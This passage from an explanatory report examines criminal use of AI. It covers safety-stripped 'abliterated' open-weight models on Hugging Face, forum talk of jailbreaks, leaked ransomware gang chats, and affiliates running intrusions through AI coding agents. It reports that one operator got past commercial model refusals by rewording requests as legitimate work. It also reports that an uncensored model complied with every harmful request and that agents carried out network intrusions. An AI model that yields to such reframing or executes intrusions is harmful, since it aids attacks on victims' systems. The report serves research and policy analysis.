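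These totals don't measure what the models can do, and a few capable uncensored models could matter more than thousands of old ones. In Lin's study, GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model from 2021 with 5.7 million downloads, counts as one model, and so would an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

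### What researchers ask of the hubs

Lin and colleagues want hubs to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for users to complain. They found that 3,826 of the 11,598 models in their study, or 33%, were also on at least one of five other platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. They sent their findings to Hugging Face and the five other platforms. OpenCSG and WiseModel thanked them and promised to use the findings to improve their services, but WiseModel hosted only one of the models. The researchers report no such promise from Hugging Face.

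Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026. The policy prohibits sexual material involving minors. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Neither rule mentions uncensored models, and a general-purpose model whose refusals have been removed isn't obviously "designed" for breaking into computers. Hugging Face could still act without a new rule, because a clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* allows it to moderate other content as machine learning advances.

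A model's advertising seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". According to Stokel-Walker, another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, as did other uploaders' models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about the difference.

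Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the "Not-For-All-Audiences" label as a tag that spares people sexual or violent content they didn't ask for, so a model can carry it without breaking any rule. The study by Lin's team, however, treats the label on 1,916 of the models as a finding that they violated the content policy.

Hugging Face has said more about image tools. It reportedly told journalists that it couldn't technically filter requests or scan outputs across its platform, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. That objection hardly applies to the proposal from Lin's team, which would involve checking models when people upload them. The team's own method works mainly from the models' pages, without running each model, but a hub that used it to delete models automatically would delete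 Mistral-7B.

People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security testers write attacks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, and novelists write about violence and sex. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the one-command program, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everyone. His distinction is reasonable, although the program has narrowed it by making safeguards easier to remove.

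Deleting an original model does little to remove its copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, often on other people's accounts. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, which suggests that a hub could do more by acting against such accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that account's models survive as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many.

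A ban on safety-stripped models would not have stopped the original WormGPT, because it was built on GPT-J, which never had safeguards. For models like this, developers would have to act earlier, by leaving harmful material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this can prevent misuse more robustly, but describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Filtering training data can only help with future models.

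## What criminals say and do among themselves

Adverts, test purchases and counts of models reveal little about what criminals do with a chatbot once they have one. Their conversations with each other provide some of that information. The largest study of these conversations, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for talk of AI.

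### What forum members say about criminal chatbots

The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI write a program from plain-language requests. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

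Of the 3,203 threads, 600 came from random samples. A language model selected the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that the selected threads alone would be misleading, because they make a small topic look like the main one. The close reading was therefore better suited to finding talk about programming than about criminal chatbot services, though the wider reading partly makes up for this.

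Many forum members asked for free access to WormGPT and its rivals or speculated about what AI would do to hacking. Others posted chats in which a bot had agreed to discuss something illegal, usually in very general terms. But members rarely described using one of the services to commit a crime. Many reviewers said the services weren't much use, and some complained that the code they produced didn't work without an expert's guidance. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these tools.

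Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time, despite the press coverage. Hughes and colleagues also cite a smaller study from February 2026, in which Benoît Dupont and two co-authors read 160 threads and also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots.

Beginners may not need criminal chatbots, because they can already get ready-made attack scripts from other forum members, and many enjoy learning from people more than from a machine. Experienced programmers mostly want help with ordinary code, which a commercial chatbot will give them without a jailbreak.

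Since early 2024, talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced talk of criminal chatbot services. By the end of that year, members were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to jailbreaking open-weight models that still had their safeguards, running them on their own computers. Nobody can block a jailbreak there because the downloaded model never changes, but these models were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave worse answers.

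The researchers take the complaints as evidence that safeguards slow criminals down even when people can get round them. That is plausible for beginners but less certain for skilled users, because anyone with a reliable jailbreak has good reason not to post it where the provider might see it.

AI had more effect on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where people already relied on automation and could often use mainstream tools. Forum members also sold sexual images made without the subject's consent. In 2023 one member charged $1 for a fake nude picture, made with an AI he said he had built with three partners. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

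### Whether the 2026 data change the verdict

The researchers later extended the archive to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 closely. From January, many forum members adopted Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software a criminal business needs rather than malware. Beginners still struggled to get anything useful, and people who finished an AI-assisted project often complained that they couldn't make money from it.

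Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and fraudsters increasingly pretended to resell access to Claude. The growth of this scam is consistent with the surge in adverts for AI accounts that Halcyon reported for the same winter.

Hughes and colleagues still concluded that, by mid-2026, AI had not caused "major structural disruption" to the hacking side of cybercrime. They changed their account of adoption, however, because AI help with coding had become normal on many forums. Their 2026 results don't discuss criminal chatbot services, so the finding that few people describe using these services rests on threads from 2025 and earlier.

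The study also has gaps that more threads wouldn't fill. Its archive covers only forums that anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups, private messages and most of what large gangs say to each other. Some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram, and people may keep quiet about what works.

The researchers reply that they found almost no market for add-ons and services based on the tools, and that such a market would exist if the tools were useful. This is a good argument about the hobbyists and small-time fraudsters who fill open forums. It is weaker for ransomware gangs, which make their money by locking victims' files and demanding payment, because a gang can earn more by keeping a useful method than by selling it to strangers.

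### The leaked chats of The Gentlemen

In May 2026, somebody leaked internal messages from The Gentlemen, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang with the second-highest number of publicly named victims that year. The gang supplies the ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep 90% of the ransom.

The leaked messages of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, run from 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026). Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages in 22 chat rooms. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) also analyses the leak. Together, the three reports describe the following uses of AI, some of which remained ideas.

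| Use | Model | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the gang's control panel | Not stated, but the administrator preferred Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | The administrator said he built it in three days with AI |
| Writing to victims during negotiations | GPT and Claude | The administrator told a colleague they would write the text |
| Answering technical questions | Not stated | A screenshot shows an answer about emailing every user of a company's project-management system |
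| Making the gang's logo | ChatGPT | The image file names ChatGPT as its source |
| Sorting stolen data | Qwen 3.5 or an uncensored model (accounts differ) | None, as a member only proposed it |
| No use stated | An abliterated version of Qwen 3.5 | None, as a member only shared it |

The administrator, who went by zeta88, added that you still have to understand the code and correct it. Another member complained that the AI was giving him useless advice. None of the three accounts of the gang's AI use mentions a criminal chatbot service or a jailbreak. An ordinary chatbot might do most of the tasks on the list without refusing, especially if nobody tells it who is asking.

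A member called qbit shared the abliterated model in April 2026, promising "zero refusals" and no restrictions. His message reads like an advert, so he may have been passing on somebody else's description without trying the model. The message proves that a member of a major gang had access to a safety-stripped model and thought his colleagues would want it, but not that anyone ran the model, let alone that it made an attack possible.

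Ransom-ISAC found no sign in the messages of AI-generated malware, automated exploitation of flaws or AI-driven movement through victims' networks. The gang got in through firewall weaknesses and stolen passwords. But the leak is only partial. Check Point Research obtained about 44 megabytes, while a screenshot posted by the leaker showed more than 16 gigabytes.

Protagor, a member of the gang, proposed renting powerful processors to run a model that would sort stolen data. KELA identifies the model as Qwen 3.5 and doesn't mention altered safeguards, whereas Ransom-ISAC translates his message as a suggestion to try "uncensored AI". Check Point Research also describes an uncensored model and quotes him admitting, "I have no idea how to do that". A timeline in Ransom-ISAC's report lists the processors as rented, but the main text describes the rental only as a proposal, and Check Point Research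 found no sign that the gang carried out the plan.

The difference between the translations may not matter much, because searching documents for bank records doesn't necessarily require a model that never refuses. A gang might also avoid commercial services because the provider could see the stolen files and close the account. An ordinary open-weight model running on rented processors would solve that problem, even with its safeguards intact.

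### Ransomware attacks run through AI agents

Later in 2026, researchers found ransomware affiliates using AI in the attacks themselves. In October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) described an AI-driven operation run by affiliates of The Gentlemen and another gang, INC, who had left seven servers exposed to the internet. The servers held AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 versions of file-locking programs, Ahmed reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026). A single exposed directory held all 8,257 messages, which came from 133 sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

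The affiliates used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that lets a language model run commands and act on the results. They connected it to commercial models hosted on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. A human operator wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion. The affiliates also used AI to track victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

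These commercial models had safeguards and sometimes refused requests. When they did, the operator jailbroke them by rewording the request to look like legitimate work instead of switching to another model, which suggests that he thought they were worth the trouble. An abliterated Qwen had been circulating inside The Gentlemen six months earlier, though these affiliates may never have seen qbit's message.

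The message count doesn't measure how much the AI contributed. SOCRadar calls password reuse the operation's "main force multiplier". In one instance, a single password opened a victim's remote-access system, servers, backups and security software. The AI helped the affiliates work through many victims, but the victims' weak security mattered at least as much. Even so, the operation goes well beyond anything in the leaked chats, where AI mostly wrote text and code.

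The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes another gang using the agent in Cursor, a mainstream programming tool. The attackers had passwords or another way into the victims' systems before they used the agent.

IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that in late November the security company CloudSEK found that an affiliate of the Rhysida gang had also left a server open. The affiliate used OpenCode for reconnaissance and for building tools, and saved notes so that a new session could continue where the last one stopped. A human chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. Most of what the affiliate tried failed, and the successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw. OpenCode can work with many different models, including ones people run privately, so finding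 it on a server doesn't show whether the model it used had safeguards.

The Rhysida discovery also shows how quickly a claim that criminals aren't using AI can go out of date. Only a week earlier, *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) had named Rhysida among the leading gangs whose affiliates were "conspicuously absent" from the move to AI attack tools. One affiliate's use of AI doesn't prove that the whole gang works this way, but it shows that even a specialist who follows ransomware campaigns daily can miss such use until somebody leaves a server open.

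### What AI developers can and cannot see

AI developers have different evidence of the same activity because they can watch what customers do on their services, as Google did with Xanthorox. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that groups involved in cyber-espionage had used coding assistants. Hughes and colleagues describe the report as showing that these groups mainly automated existing open-source hacking tools rather than inventing new methods. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of the attempts failed.

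Google has since reported on attackers using ARTEX, a tool for automating intrusions with AI, and BushidoToken notes that Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI have also described such tools. These reports and the exposed servers both show that attackers are using AI to run intrusions, often with existing tools. But developers generally don't publish the data behind their reports, so outsiders can't check how typical the cases are.

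A developer's records are good evidence that somebody misused its own models, but they can't show how often criminals use uncensored ones, because requests to a model downloaded and run on someone's own computer never reach the company that made it. Ransom-ISAC points out that this leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic and removes the risk of losing an account. So if developers publish many cases involving their own services and none involving abliterated models, that doesn't show whether criminals use abliterated models rarely or often.

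The same problem makes it hard to judge whether safeguards are working. Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak and sees fewer malicious requests the following month. The developer's records would look the same whether the criminals had given up or moved to a model on their own hardware.

Leaked chats and exposed servers can reveal private use because they come from the criminals themselves. An open server might contain the model or settings that identify it, and gang members might discuss what they run. SOCRadar's case is informative because the records came from the affiliates' own machines, and they pointed to commercial models. But researchers find only the servers that careless people leave open, and read only the chats that somebody steals. They would miss an affiliate who ran an abliterated model on a well-secured computer and never mentioned it.
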